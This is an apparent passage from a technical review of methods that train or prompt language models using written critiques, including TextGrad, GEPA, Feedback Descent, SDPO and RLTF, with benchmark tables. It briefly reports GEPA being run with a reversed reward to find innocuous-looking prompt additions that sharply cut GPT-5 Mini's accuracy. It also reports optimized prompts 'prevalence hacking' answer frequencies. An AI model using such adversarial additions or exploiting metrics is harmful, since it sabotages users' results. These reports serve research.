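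The constants in the general bound are also large. In the five-step problem with corrections, the bound guarantees nothing better than losing the full reward in every round for about the first 370,000 rounds. A learner that applies the corrections needs six rounds. The bound allows for noisy critiques, which this example doesn't have, but it is still a poor estimate of how fast a learner can be.

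The dimension can be misleadingly large. Suppose rewards can take any values, and the critic always names a best action but never mentions the others. The other actions' rewards stay unknown, so the dimension is unbounded, yet HELiX succeeds after one critique because of step 2. Xu and colleagues therefore say that their measure is not a lower bound on the difficulty of learning, and leave finding one as an open problem. The original eluder dimension has a similar weakness. According to the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it is exponentially large even for a single unit of a common type of neural network, which a different algorithm can learn more efficiently. Direct counting also shows that pass/fail rewards require exponentially many attempts in the five-step problem, so that result doesn't depend on either measure.

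As with gradients, bias in the critiques keeps the error bound from shrinking to zero. If the true hypothesis's average loss can exceed the lowest average loss among the hypotheses by Δ, the bound on average regret levels off at a value proportional to √Δ, so reducing that value tenfold requires a verifier with a hundredth of the bias. Errors of up to δ in the rewards that the learner derives from its hypotheses add at most 2δ to the regret in each round.

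### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX that used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to play two text-based games. In Battleship, taken from *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships. After each shot, the game showed whether it had hit a ship, which ship it had hit, and a map of its earlier shots. In Minesweeper, the model had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares, and each uncovered square showed the number of mines next to it. The researchers evaluated the model using a reward it never saw, which included, for example, 0.5 for hitting a ship without sinking it.

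The model couldn't list every hypothesis, so on each turn it proposed three, along with the best action under each. It then rated each action under each hypothesis from 0 to 1, which gave a 3 × 3 table. If one action had the top rating under all three hypotheses, the program took it. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest rating in the table, breaking ties in favour of the one the model listed first.

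The main baseline was the same model with a chain-of-thought prompt, which produced one line of reasoning and one action per turn. A second baseline sometimes replaced that action with an unusual one, half the time at first and then less often. HELiX earned more total reward than the main baseline in both games. It did better still when it broke ties in favor of the action whose rating stood out most from the ratings of random actions under the same hypothesis. An earlier version of the paper also included the word game Wordle, with feedback limited to the first wrong letter, as in the second row of the table above. HELiX was ahead there too, but by a smaller margin than in the other two games.

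To achieve these gains, HELiX used 4.0 times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, and the baseline was not given the same number of tokens. Without Step 2, HELiX used even more, 4.5 times as many as the baseline in Battleship and 4.6 times as many in Minesweeper.

The experiments support weighing several hypotheses before acting, but they provide little evidence about how critiques compare with rewards. In Battleship, "hit" and "miss" report facts without giving advice, and they nearly reveal the hidden reward. None of the baselines learned from that reward.

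The hypotheses were also much looser than the theory requires. One was that a two-cell ship might lie in a certain corner and that square A5 was worth checking. The model then had to rate each action by whether it agreed with this hypothesis, so A5 scored 1. When every hypothesis's suggested action scores 1, ties must be common and the order of the list decides many moves. This may be why the better tie-breaking rule helped.

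### Language models as verifiers

The practical version of HELiX relies on the model to propose hypotheses that fit the history, with no separate verifier to check them. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at about 96% of steps. This version can recover when the true hypothesis is missing because the model proposes new hypotheses on every turn, unlike the robots, which cannot recover after a wrong cut.

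Another Battleship study suggests that weaker models need help with this bookkeeping. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), players could ask yes/no questions about the board as well as shoot. Without help, 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout, one of the weaker models, could not have given it new information. The researchers then added a program that sampled complete boards and reweighted them after each answer. The program multiplies a board's weight by 1 − ε if the board fits the answer and by ε if it doesn't, where ε is the assumed rate of wrong answers. With ε = 0.1, one contradictory answer makes a board nine times less likely relative to boards that fit, but doesn't eliminate it. Using these boards to choose its questions and shots, Llama-4-Scout raised its win rate against people from 8% to 82%, and against GPT-5 from 0% to 67%.

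A program can do this in Battleship because it can generate boards and translate questions into code. Critiques of an essay or a travel plan are harder to check. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) address unreliable interpretation by testing each requirement before adopting it. If a user rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s", their method, TRACE, treats "from the 1990s" as a proposal. It recommends several films from that decade and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. If a false requirement had a 70% chance of surviving each test, it would have only a 17% chance of surviving five independent tests.

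Li and colleagues compared TRACE with adopting every requirement immediately, on a film recommendation task from LLF-Bench. TRACE succeeded in 90% of runs, and the best version of immediate adoption succeeded in 23%. When the researchers replaced half of the extracted requirements with false ones, the rates fell to 60% and 8%. TRACE updates its requirements without using scores or comparisons, and the researchers used the success rate only in the final evaluation.

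This robustness depends on the verifier, the part of the system that detects contradictions. In those tests, the verifier was a set of hand-written rules. In a variant of TRACE that uses critiques only to reject wrong guesses, 57% of runs with these rules produced an acceptable recommendation at some point, compared with 21% when a language model replaced the rules.

A learner that has identified the right hypothesis must also be able to act on it. Li and colleagues tested this on travel planning with two language models. The small Qwen3-4B had identified all of the user's stated requirements by the end in 84% of cases, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash had done so in 86%. But only 16% of Qwen3-4B's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

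## Critiques that revise prompts and other text

Most systems that learn from written critiques keep no list of hypotheses to eliminate. They repeat a simpler loop:

1. A language model proposes a text, such as a prompt, a program or the formula of a molecule.
2. A critic comments on it. The critic can be a person, another model or a program that reports test results.
3. A model rewrites the text with the comments in view.

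The weights of every model stay fixed, so whatever the system learns has to be in the text or the comments.

Critiquing and revising text trains a policy only if the policy uses that text again, as it does with a prompt. Revising a single answer, drawing or molecule improves only that output. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) calls the first case prompt optimization and the second instance optimization. Some of the largest gains from critiques come from instance optimization, so those gains are only indirect evidence about training policies.

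### How a new prompt changes a policy

A language model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it, including the prompt. If p is the prompt and θ the weights, the policy is

π_p(y | x) = π_θ(y | p, x)

Editing p changes these probabilities for every input x, even though θ stays the same. The objective becomes J(p), the average reward with prompt p, and the search is over texts instead of numbers.

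For example, Yuksekgonul and colleagues started with a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to think step by step about object-counting questions. The revised prompt instead told it to list each item with its quantity and add up the quantities. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. GPT-3.5 could already add, but the new prompt made it more likely to write out the list first.

A prompt can also carry over to another model, which a change to the weights can't easily do. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improved prompts for the small model Qwen3 8B and then tested them on GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average accuracy on six tasks rose by 9.0 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But the model has to process the whole prompt every time it runs. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a prompt for checking an agent's actions from 358 tokens to 1,599, and raised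 accuracy by 1.5 points on one set of cases and 2.8 on another.

### Functions and poems

Nie and colleagues distinguished directional from non-directional feedback in 2023 and tested both on problems with a known best answer. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find the lowest point of four standard two-variable test functions (Booth, McCormick, Rosenbrock and six-hump camel), avoiding functions whose lowest point is (0, 0) because the models tended to guess that point immediately. At each of ten steps, the model saw its earlier guesses with their function values and made a new guess. Some runs added the gradient as directional feedback. Others added non-directional feedback, which gave the coordinate to change but not the direction. Each condition had ten trials.

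Feedback helped both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, making their final guesses about as good as those of gradient descent with a small fixed step size. GPT-4 could also make progress from the earlier values alone, whereas GPT-3.5 often failed to reach the lowest point. Directions that a model worked out from those values were better than no feedback but not as good as the true gradient.

The second test trained a policy by having one model rewrite the prompt for another, which had to write poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line. The second model wasn't shown its earlier mistakes, so any improvement had to come from the prompt. The reward was the share of correct lines. Directional feedback gave the number of syllables in a line and whether it needed more or fewer. The optimizer reliably found better prompts on all four tasks within ten rounds, partly because it rejected any prompt that lowered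 the average reward. Reflexion, an agent that reflects on its past attempts, had no such rule to keep it from getting worse.

Later work extended this loop. TextGrad passes critiques back through systems made of several model calls, GEPA keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single best one, and Feedback Descent shows the reviser earlier critiques as well as the latest.

### TextGrad

TextGrad imitates the chain rule, which developers use to calculate how a weight deep inside a neural network affects the final error. Suppose one model answers a question and a second evaluates the answer. TextGrad then makes three requests to a language model:

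1. How should the answer change to earn a better evaluation?
2. Given that criticism, how should the prompt change?
3. Rewrite the prompt accordingly.

In a longer chain, it repeats the second request for each earlier part of the system. When it uses several training questions at once, it joins the criticisms end to end, whereas a numerical method would add up gradients.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to improve prompts for GPT-3.5. The stronger GPT-4o critiqued and revised the prompts over 12 rounds, with three training questions in each. They kept a new prompt only if it did better on validation questions. Their main baseline was DSPy, which searches for worked examples to put in the prompt. TextGrad beat DSPy by 7 points at counting objects and tied with it at sorting words and school mathematics.

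Another of their experiments came closer to working without scores. GPT-4o criticized and revised its own answers to difficult science questions three times, without seeing the right answers, and a majority vote over all the versions decided the final answer. Accuracy rose from 51% to 55%, but the baseline was a single answer, so the vote may account for some or all of the gain. This was also instance optimization, which left the policy unchanged for the next question.

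### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a simple prompt and scores it on every validation example. It then repeats these steps until it runs out of budget:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool, favouring those with the best score on many validation examples.
2. Run the system on three training examples, and collect a score and written feedback for each.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the record of each run, the scores and the feedback, and ask for a better prompt.
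4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on every validation example.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If a system has several prompts, it revises them in turn.

The first step keeps the search from focusing on one early success. Suppose prompt A solves six of eight validation problems and prompt B solves only the other two. A search that always revises the highest-scoring prompt would ignore B. GEPA picks B to revise a quarter of the time, because B may contain a useful idea that A lacks.

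This way of using scores accounts for much of GEPA's gains. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, prompts from the full method raised average accuracy by 12.4 points. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the rest of the method but always revised the best prompt, the gain fell to 6.1 points.

They also compared GEPA with GRPO, which updated the model's weights from scores alone. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, including its evaluation.

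| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
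| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

On average, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO and scored 6 points higher. The largest difference in rollouts was on IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, 35 times fewer than GRPO's total. GRPO did better on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 problems. These GRPO runs trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, but the gap was similar when GRPO trained all the weights on HoVer.

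GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts for selection. It needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training examples, which produce the critiques, to reach its best results. The rollout count excludes the model calls that read feedback and write new prompts, so it doesn't measure all the compute used.

The scores also determine what counts as an improvement. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, so that GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. One prompt it found, which included trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, cut accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%.

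### GEPA in 2026

Other researchers have since run GEPA, mostly as a baseline for new ways of writing prompts. *ROMA* (2026) reports GEPA scores of 62.0% on HotpotQA, 30.0% on AIME-2025 and 85.6% on the privacy task. The first two are close to the original results for Qwen3 8B and the third is about 6 points lower, but this is a loose check because the set-ups may differ. *ROMA* compares GEPA with a modified version, not with GRPO, so it doesn't test the claimed savings over reinforcement learning.

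GEPA needs enough budget to score its candidates. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 runs with a budget of 250 calls returned the original five-word prompt. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of runs did so, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

The choice of examples to criticize matters too. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) adds a model that picks informative tasks and retrieves earlier successes for the reviser to consult. At the same total cost, it beat plain GEPA in seven of eight comparisons, and its average gain across all eight was 10.1 points. GEPA can't help much when a model already does nearly as well as it can. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), it did not improve on the starting prompt for a nearly saturated mathematics test.

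### Feedback Descent

Feedback Descent replaces its current best text only when an evaluator prefers the new version. The evaluator also explains each choice, and the method adds the explanation to its history whether or not it replaces the text.

Lee and colleagues tested this on drawings, prompts and molecules. For drawings, a model wrote code for pictures of subjects such as unicorns and city skylines, and GPT-5-mini judged pairs of pictures by one of five styles. GPT-5-mini compared each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. After five rounds, the revised drawings won at least 80% of comparisons with directly prompted ones in 39 of 40 combinations of subject, style and starting point, and 50% in the other. This experiment used comparisons throughout and no numerical scores. The same judge guided the revisions and decided the results, so part of the gain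 may be specific to that judge.

Feedback Descent tested prompt optimization on four of GEPA's tasks and took the GRPO and GEPA results from the GEPA paper instead of rerunning those methods. With Qwen3 8B, Feedback Descent scored 60.0% on HotpotQA, 60.0% on HoVer, 38.8% on IFBench and 90.9% on PUPA. Its average was 62.4%, compared with 61.3% for GEPA and 51.1% for GRPO. With GPT-4.1 Mini, Feedback Descent averaged 66.6% and GEPA 67.0%. The two methods use critiques quite differently but did about equally well, and both beat the one set of GRPO runs.

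The molecule experiment provides the most detailed evidence about critiques. The task was to design molecules that bind to one of six proteins and also resemble usable drugs. A simulation called docking estimates the binding, and more negative values are better. The score is

score = −(docking value) − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness)

where drug-likeness lies between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues compared their method with established algorithms and with versions of itself that received less feedback.

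| Method | Average score on six proteins |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Bayesian optimization on molecular graphs | 9.46 |
| REINVENT (reinforcement learning) | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent with only "better" or "worse" | 8.17 |
| Independent attempts, no feedback | 8.13 |
| TextGrad | 7.89 |
| Feedback Descent with critiques shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

The result with full critiques slightly exceeds 9.89, the average across proteins of the best score in a database of 260,000 molecules. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, an article about the work, reports that REINVENT needed on average 3.8 times as many docking runs as Feedback Descent.

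With only the better/worse bit, scores were about the same as with no feedback, so nearly all the improvement came from the rest of the critique. But the improvement varied a lot between proteins. For ADRB1, full critiques raised the score from 5.86 to 10.62, which accounts for almost half of the average gain over the single bit. For CDK2, they raised it only from 9.44 to 9.80.

TextGrad used critiques but did no better than independent attempts. Lee and colleagues think this is because TextGrad revises each molecule using only the latest feedback. Both methods ran for 1,000 steps, far more than the ten that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for molecules.

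Lee and colleagues also shuffled only some of the critiques for three of the proteins.

| Protein | No critiques shuffled | A quarter shuffled | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 10.62 | 9.28 | 10.21 | 6.60 |
| PGR | 9.62 | 9.14 | 8.92 | 8.39 |
| PPARG | 10.19 | 8.16 | 8.75 | 6.78 |

The paper describes this as a graceful decline, but for ADRB1 and PPARG the score was higher with half of the critiques shuffled than with a quarter. More noise is unlikely to help, so chance differences between runs probably explain the reversal. The table supports the conclusion that completely shuffled critiques do harm, but it can't show how much noise the method tolerates.

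In a separate check, a language model compared a new molecule with the true feedback and with scrambled feedback, and picked the one the molecule followed more closely. It picked the true feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons, so the reviser was using the content of the critiques.

### Tests of the gradient metaphor

The prompt experiments by Melcer and colleagues support the opposite conclusion. As described earlier, wrong answer keys did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the revised prompts, and extra passes through the training questions did not make the prompts fit those questions more closely. The researchers also tested three changes to the method.

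| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask for a new prompt in one step, without TextGrad's chain of requests | Worse on logic puzzles, no significant difference on science or arithmetic |
| Leave the right answers out of the feedback | Worse on logic puzzles, no significant drop elsewhere |
| Ask the model to improve the prompt without any training examples | Better than the original prompt on science and arithmetic |

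The significant drops in the first two rows appeared only in runs that accepted every new prompt. Melcer and colleagues did 30 of these runs for each setting, which gave them about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. They did only five runs per setting in which prompts were selected by validation score, which gave them a 12% chance. The lack of a significant difference in those runs is therefore only weak evidence that there was no effect.

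The researchers think critiques mostly produce general advice, but a prompt can also exploit how often each answer occurs, which they call prevalence hacking. One prompt, for example, included the false rule never to accept "unknown" in logic puzzles. When the researchers tested each of its eight sections separately, the section with this rule affected accuracy.

Scores may have helped mainly by letting the researchers try more prompts. In a follow-up on logic puzzles, checking one new prompt per round against validation questions was no better than accepting every prompt, but choosing the best of five was significantly better. There was also weak evidence that accurate scores mattered when the critiques were wrong. On arithmetic, with feedback based on a wrong answer key, selecting prompts by correct validation scores beat selecting them by incorrect ones (p = 0.024, with five runs each).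 The other two tasks showed no such difference.

The docking and prompt results are compatible because the two tasks need different kinds of feedback. A useful edit to a molecule depends on that molecule's structure, so a critique of another molecule is misleading. A prompt has to work on many questions, and advice to check the arithmetic is useful even if the critic had the wrong answer. Shuffling also replaces the entire critique, while a critic given a wrong answer key still has the original question and the model's reasoning.

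The results may change with newer models. Melcer and colleagues note that earlier work found steady improvement over many rounds, but recent models write a fairly complex prompt on their first attempt.

### Where scores and comparisons remain

Of the experiments in this section, only those on science questions and drawings use no numerical score to revise the text or choose among versions.

| Experiment | What the reviser sees | Choice among candidates | Final evaluation |
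|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, functions | Function values and feedback | None, each guess follows the last | Distance from the lowest value |
| Nie and colleagues, poems | Reward and feedback | Average reward | Reward |
| TextGrad, science questions | Self-criticism | Majority vote | Accuracy |
| TextGrad, prompts | Criticism based on right answers | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
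| GEPA | Scores and written feedback | Scores on training and validation examples | Test score |
| Feedback Descent, drawings | Reasons for each preference | Comparison | Comparison |
| Feedback Descent, prompts | Critiques built from successes and failures | Validation accuracy | Test score |
| Feedback Descent, molecules | Docking score and chemical properties | Docking score | Docking score |

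The prompt version of Feedback Descent depends on scores to produce its critiques. To compare two prompts, the system groups the training examples by which prompt answered correctly. A language model then suggests patterns that might explain the differences, and a statistical test filters them. The reviser reads the remaining patterns as the critique.

For molecules, the reviser sees the best examples so far, sorted by score. Stanford AI Lab gives an example with a docking value of −6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, from which the reward can be calculated as 6.8 − 10 × (1 − 0.824) = 5.04. The critique therefore supplements the score instead of replacing it. TextGrad's critic also receives the docking and drug-likeness values when it works on molecules.

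Prompts are still selected by score even when a stronger model revises them. *RLPE* (2026) ran GEPA and TextGrad with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviser and chose each final prompt by its validation score.

### Direction or extra information

A critique can help by giving a direction or by supplying facts that a score leaves out, and these experiments rarely separate the two. In the tests on functions, the directional feedback was the whole gradient, which gives the steepness along both coordinates as well as the signs. The non-directional feedback was one bit indicating which coordinate to change. An advantage for the gradient could therefore come from its extra detail, and giving only the two signs would have tested direction more fairly. The feedback on poems also gave more than a direction, because a count of nine syllables in a seven-syllable line shows how many to cut.

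The critiques of molecules may contain no explicit direction. The feedback that Lee and colleagues print for pentane, one of the starting molecules, consists of the score and more than 30 properties, such as the number of rings and how well the molecule dissolves in fat, with no advice on what to change. The reviser has to infer a direction by comparing molecules and using its knowledge of chemistry. In the article's example, one molecule binds better than another and contains a basic amine (a nitrogen group that can attach to the protein), so a chemist would try adding an amine to the other. The fall from 9.91 to 8.17 when the feedback is cut to the better/worse bit therefore measures the value of all this information, not of directional advice.

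GEPA's results fit the same pattern. Its largest leads over GRPO were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback lists the relevant documents that the system failed to find. On PUPA, the feedback only splits the score into one number for response quality and one for leaked information, yet GEPA led by 5 points. GEPA also instructs its reviser to collect specialized facts about the task and put them in the prompt. In a test on code for a new type of chip, the feedback included passages from technical manuals related to each error, which are reference material rather than critiques. Average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4% to 31%.

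A researcher could isolate the effect of direction by keeping every fact in a critique and reversing only the advice, so that "9 syllables, use fewer" becomes "9 syllables, use more". If the revised text improved just as much, the improvement would be due to the facts rather than the advice. Shuffled critiques and wrong answer keys don't test this, because both change the facts as well as any direction they imply.

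## Critiques that change a model's weights

A revised prompt has to accompany every question, and it can only bring out what the weights already make possible. Training on critiques can change the weights instead, so that a model does better on its first attempt with no critic present. Researchers have tried four main ways of translating critiques into weight changes:

- compare the probability of each token in an answer with and without the critique in view
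- have the model revise its answer, and train it to give the revised answer straight away
- train the model on answers labelled with their critiques, then ask it for an answer that would earn praise
- convert the critique into small rewards for individual passages

### From a remark to an advantage for each token

SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), published in January 2026, is the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues discussed in the first section. A copy of the model, which they call the self-teacher, rereads an answer with the feedback in its context. It only assigns probabilities to the answer's tokens and their alternatives, without generating new text.

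At one position in the answer, let p_v be the probability of token v without the feedback, and q_v its probability with the feedback. Training lowers the divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_v ln(p_v/q_v)

added up over all positions, with q held fixed. The gradient of this sum has two parts, Σ ∇p_v ln(p_v/q_v) and Σ ∇p_v. The second is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since ∇p_v = p_v ∇log p_v, a step that lowers the divergence is

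θ ← θ + α Σ p_v A_v ∇log p_v, where A_v = ln(q_v/p_v)

This is a policy gradient update with the advantage A_v in place of the reward minus the baseline. A_v is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely.

In the earlier example, the model wrote `range(1, n + 1)` and was told "Don't include n." Suppose that after `range(1, n` the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and that the remark changed these to 0.2 and 0.8. The plus sign then has an advantage of ln(0.2/0.9), or −1.50, and the bracket has an advantage of ln(0.8/0.1), or +2.08. Training makes `range(1, n)` more likely, although nobody wrote out the correct code.

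The remark contains no number, so the sizes 1.50 and 2.08 come from how far it shifts the model's own probabilities. This solves the problem of step length, but it measures steps by the model's confidence rather than by the reward. The steps shrink to zero once the policy behaves like the self-teacher, even if that behaviour doesn't maximize J. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their advantages are biased estimates of the gradient of J, and accept the bias in return for less noise.

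The self-teacher changes during training because it shares the policy's weights. When nothing limited these changes, training eventually broke down, and accuracy on a coding test peaked at 36.1%. A self-teacher frozen at its initial weights reached 48.8%, and one whose weights slowly followed the policy's reached about 50%. Hübotter and colleagues also replaced the divergence above with a symmetric one, which made training more stable.

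### SDPO on programming problems

The coding test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems. When a program failed, the model received feedback such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the error. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, started at 27.9%. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers.

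Training and the final evaluation used the same problems, but training used a random half of each problem's tests and the evaluation used all of them. The results therefore show how well each method learns a given set of problems, and are weaker evidence of how well it handles new ones. On unrelated tasks, such as following instructions and answering general questions, the average score fell slightly under both methods, from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

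SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but GRPO did better with the older and smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8B model.

The self-teacher receives the error message and, if there is one, a successful attempt at the same problem. Hübotter and colleagues measured how much each contributes.

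| What the self-teacher reads | Its accuracy before training | Policy's accuracy after training for up to 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Giving the self-teacher only test output raised accuracy by 12 points, to slightly below the 41.2% that GRPO reached in a longer run. Giving it only a successful attempt did about as well as GRPO, which also uses only pass/fail results. Accuracy was clearly higher than GRPO's when the self-teacher had both. Because the algorithm was the same, the 5.7 points gained by adding test output to a successful attempt are the paper's best estimate of what written feedback adds to a pass/fail result.

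SDPO beats GRPO partly because its updates are finer-grained. When the researchers averaged all the advantages in an answer into a single number, as in GRPO, SDPO lost accuracy but still did better than GRPO. So the feedback helped even when compressed into one scalar per answer.

Written feedback is most clearly useful before a model's first success. On nine very hard problems, the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving each one in 64 attempts. SDPO trained the model on each problem separately, updating the weights after every 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the context. SDPO solved one of these problems after 321 attempts, and neither alternative did.

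Until a solution appears, there is no successful attempt to give the self-teacher as an example, and a pass/fail reward would produce no update under GRPO. The weights change only in response to the test output, and the score only determines when training stops. This is direct evidence that feedback can move weights in a useful direction without a reward, although it comes from few problems and from an automatic check that doesn't make the mistakes a human or model critic might.

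### SDPO without written feedback

Hübotter and colleagues also report averages of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO on science questions and tool use. The only feedback in these experiments was a successful attempt from the same group, so they compare two ways of using pass/fail results and do not test critiques.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | Qwen3-8B: SDPO | Olmo3-7B: GRPO | Olmo3-7B: SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
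| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Each figure is the highest accuracy reached within five hours of training. About nine-tenths of SDPO's average lead comes from chemistry, and the lead averages only 0.4 points over the other eight comparisons. In biology, SDPO was well ahead of standard GRPO after one hour with both models, but GRPO had overtaken it by five hours. GRPO also scored higher on tool use with Olmo3-7B.

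### Learning from revised answers

Song and colleagues study a setting they call reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), where critiques are available only during training. The model answers a question x, a judge writes a critique, and the model writes a revised answer y₁. Their self-distillation method then trains the model to give y₁ in response to the original question, without the critique:

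θ ← θ + α (r(y₁) − b) ∇log π(y₁ | x)

In this method, the model uses the critique to write a better second answer in full. The model then learns from that answer, with a reward setting the sign and size of the update. SDPO instead adjusts the tokens of the failed answer.

If the baseline b is the average reward of the revised answers, as in GRPO, the update is zero whenever all the revisions are right. Suppose one of eight first attempts is right, and after the critiques all eight answers are right. Every revision scores 1, so b is also 1 and the model learns nothing from the improvement. This happens more often as the critiques get better. If revised answers are right 95% of the time, groups of eight give no update 66% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore use the average reward of the first attempts as b. In the example b is then 0.125, so every correct revision gets an advantage of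 0.875. That advantage falls to zero only when all the first attempts are right and the model no longer needs the critique.

They also had to choose between bias and noise. The revised answer comes from a model that has read the critique, so an unbiased update must weight each answer by π(y₁ | x) divided by its probability given the critique. This ratio is a product over tokens, so if each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. A few answers with large ratios can dominate training. In their experiments, leaving out the ratio worked better than including it, even with its size limited, so they accepted the bias.

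Song and colleagues' other method trains the model to predict the critique itself, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can then learn from the critique of an attempt that earns no reward. They analyse a simplified setting in which estimating even one component of the gradient from rewards alone takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, where ε is the initial success rate. Predicting critiques provides information from every attempt if the critiques are varied enough.

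They trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B, and tested first attempts without any critique.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, no critiques | GRPO, critiques in context | Learning from revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
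| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on a set called DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench stories (score out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In the "critiques in context" version, GRPO rewarded both the first and the revised answers. The model received the same critiques, but on most tasks its first attempts were no better than those of a model trained by GRPO without critiques. It had learned to use critiques, which did not help it answer without a critic. Feedback Descent, which does not change the weights, stayed at 5.5% on the logic puzzles but scored 8.25 on the stories, higher than both versions of GRPO. RLTF's gains were much smaller in mathematics than on the puzzles.

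To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a single sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from revised answers then worked less well on both the logic puzzles and MATH500, so the model was using the rest of the critique. But the judge has about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's knowledge, which GRPO without critiques could not obtain.

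### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

A critique can also serve as a label. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) puts each critique in front of the question and trains the model to reproduce the answer that received it. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns what kind of answer goes with a critique such as "incoherent and incomplete". At test time, the user puts a favourable critique in front of the question to prompt a good answer.

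If π_ref is the original model and c a critique, the ideal result of this training is

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(c | x, y)

where P(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic would respond to answer y with c. For example, suppose a model gives a clear answer 20% of the time and a rambling one 80% of the time. The critic says "correct and easy to follow" about 90% of the clear answers and 30% of the rambling ones. If the user asks for an answer that would receive this comment, the share of clear answers rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%.

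Luo and colleagues prove that this policy maximizes the average of log P(c | x, y), minus a penalty for drift from the original model. The method is therefore equivalent to training on a reward, without calculating it. A further round of training strengthens the effect. The model answers questions conditioned on favourable critiques, the critic comments on the new answers, and the model trains on those answers with their actual critiques as labels.

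In the experiments, the small model GPT-5-nano wrote the critiques and a score in the same response, and GRPO trained on the score. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.0% to 38.7% with critiques and to 38.4% with scores. On general reasoning, it reached 47.8% with critiques and 47.5% with the best method that used scores. The two approaches effectively tied, which shows that critiques can replace scores from the same critic, but not that the critiques' extra content helped. The 38.7% also depended on training settings, since the default version of the critique method reached only 35.3%.

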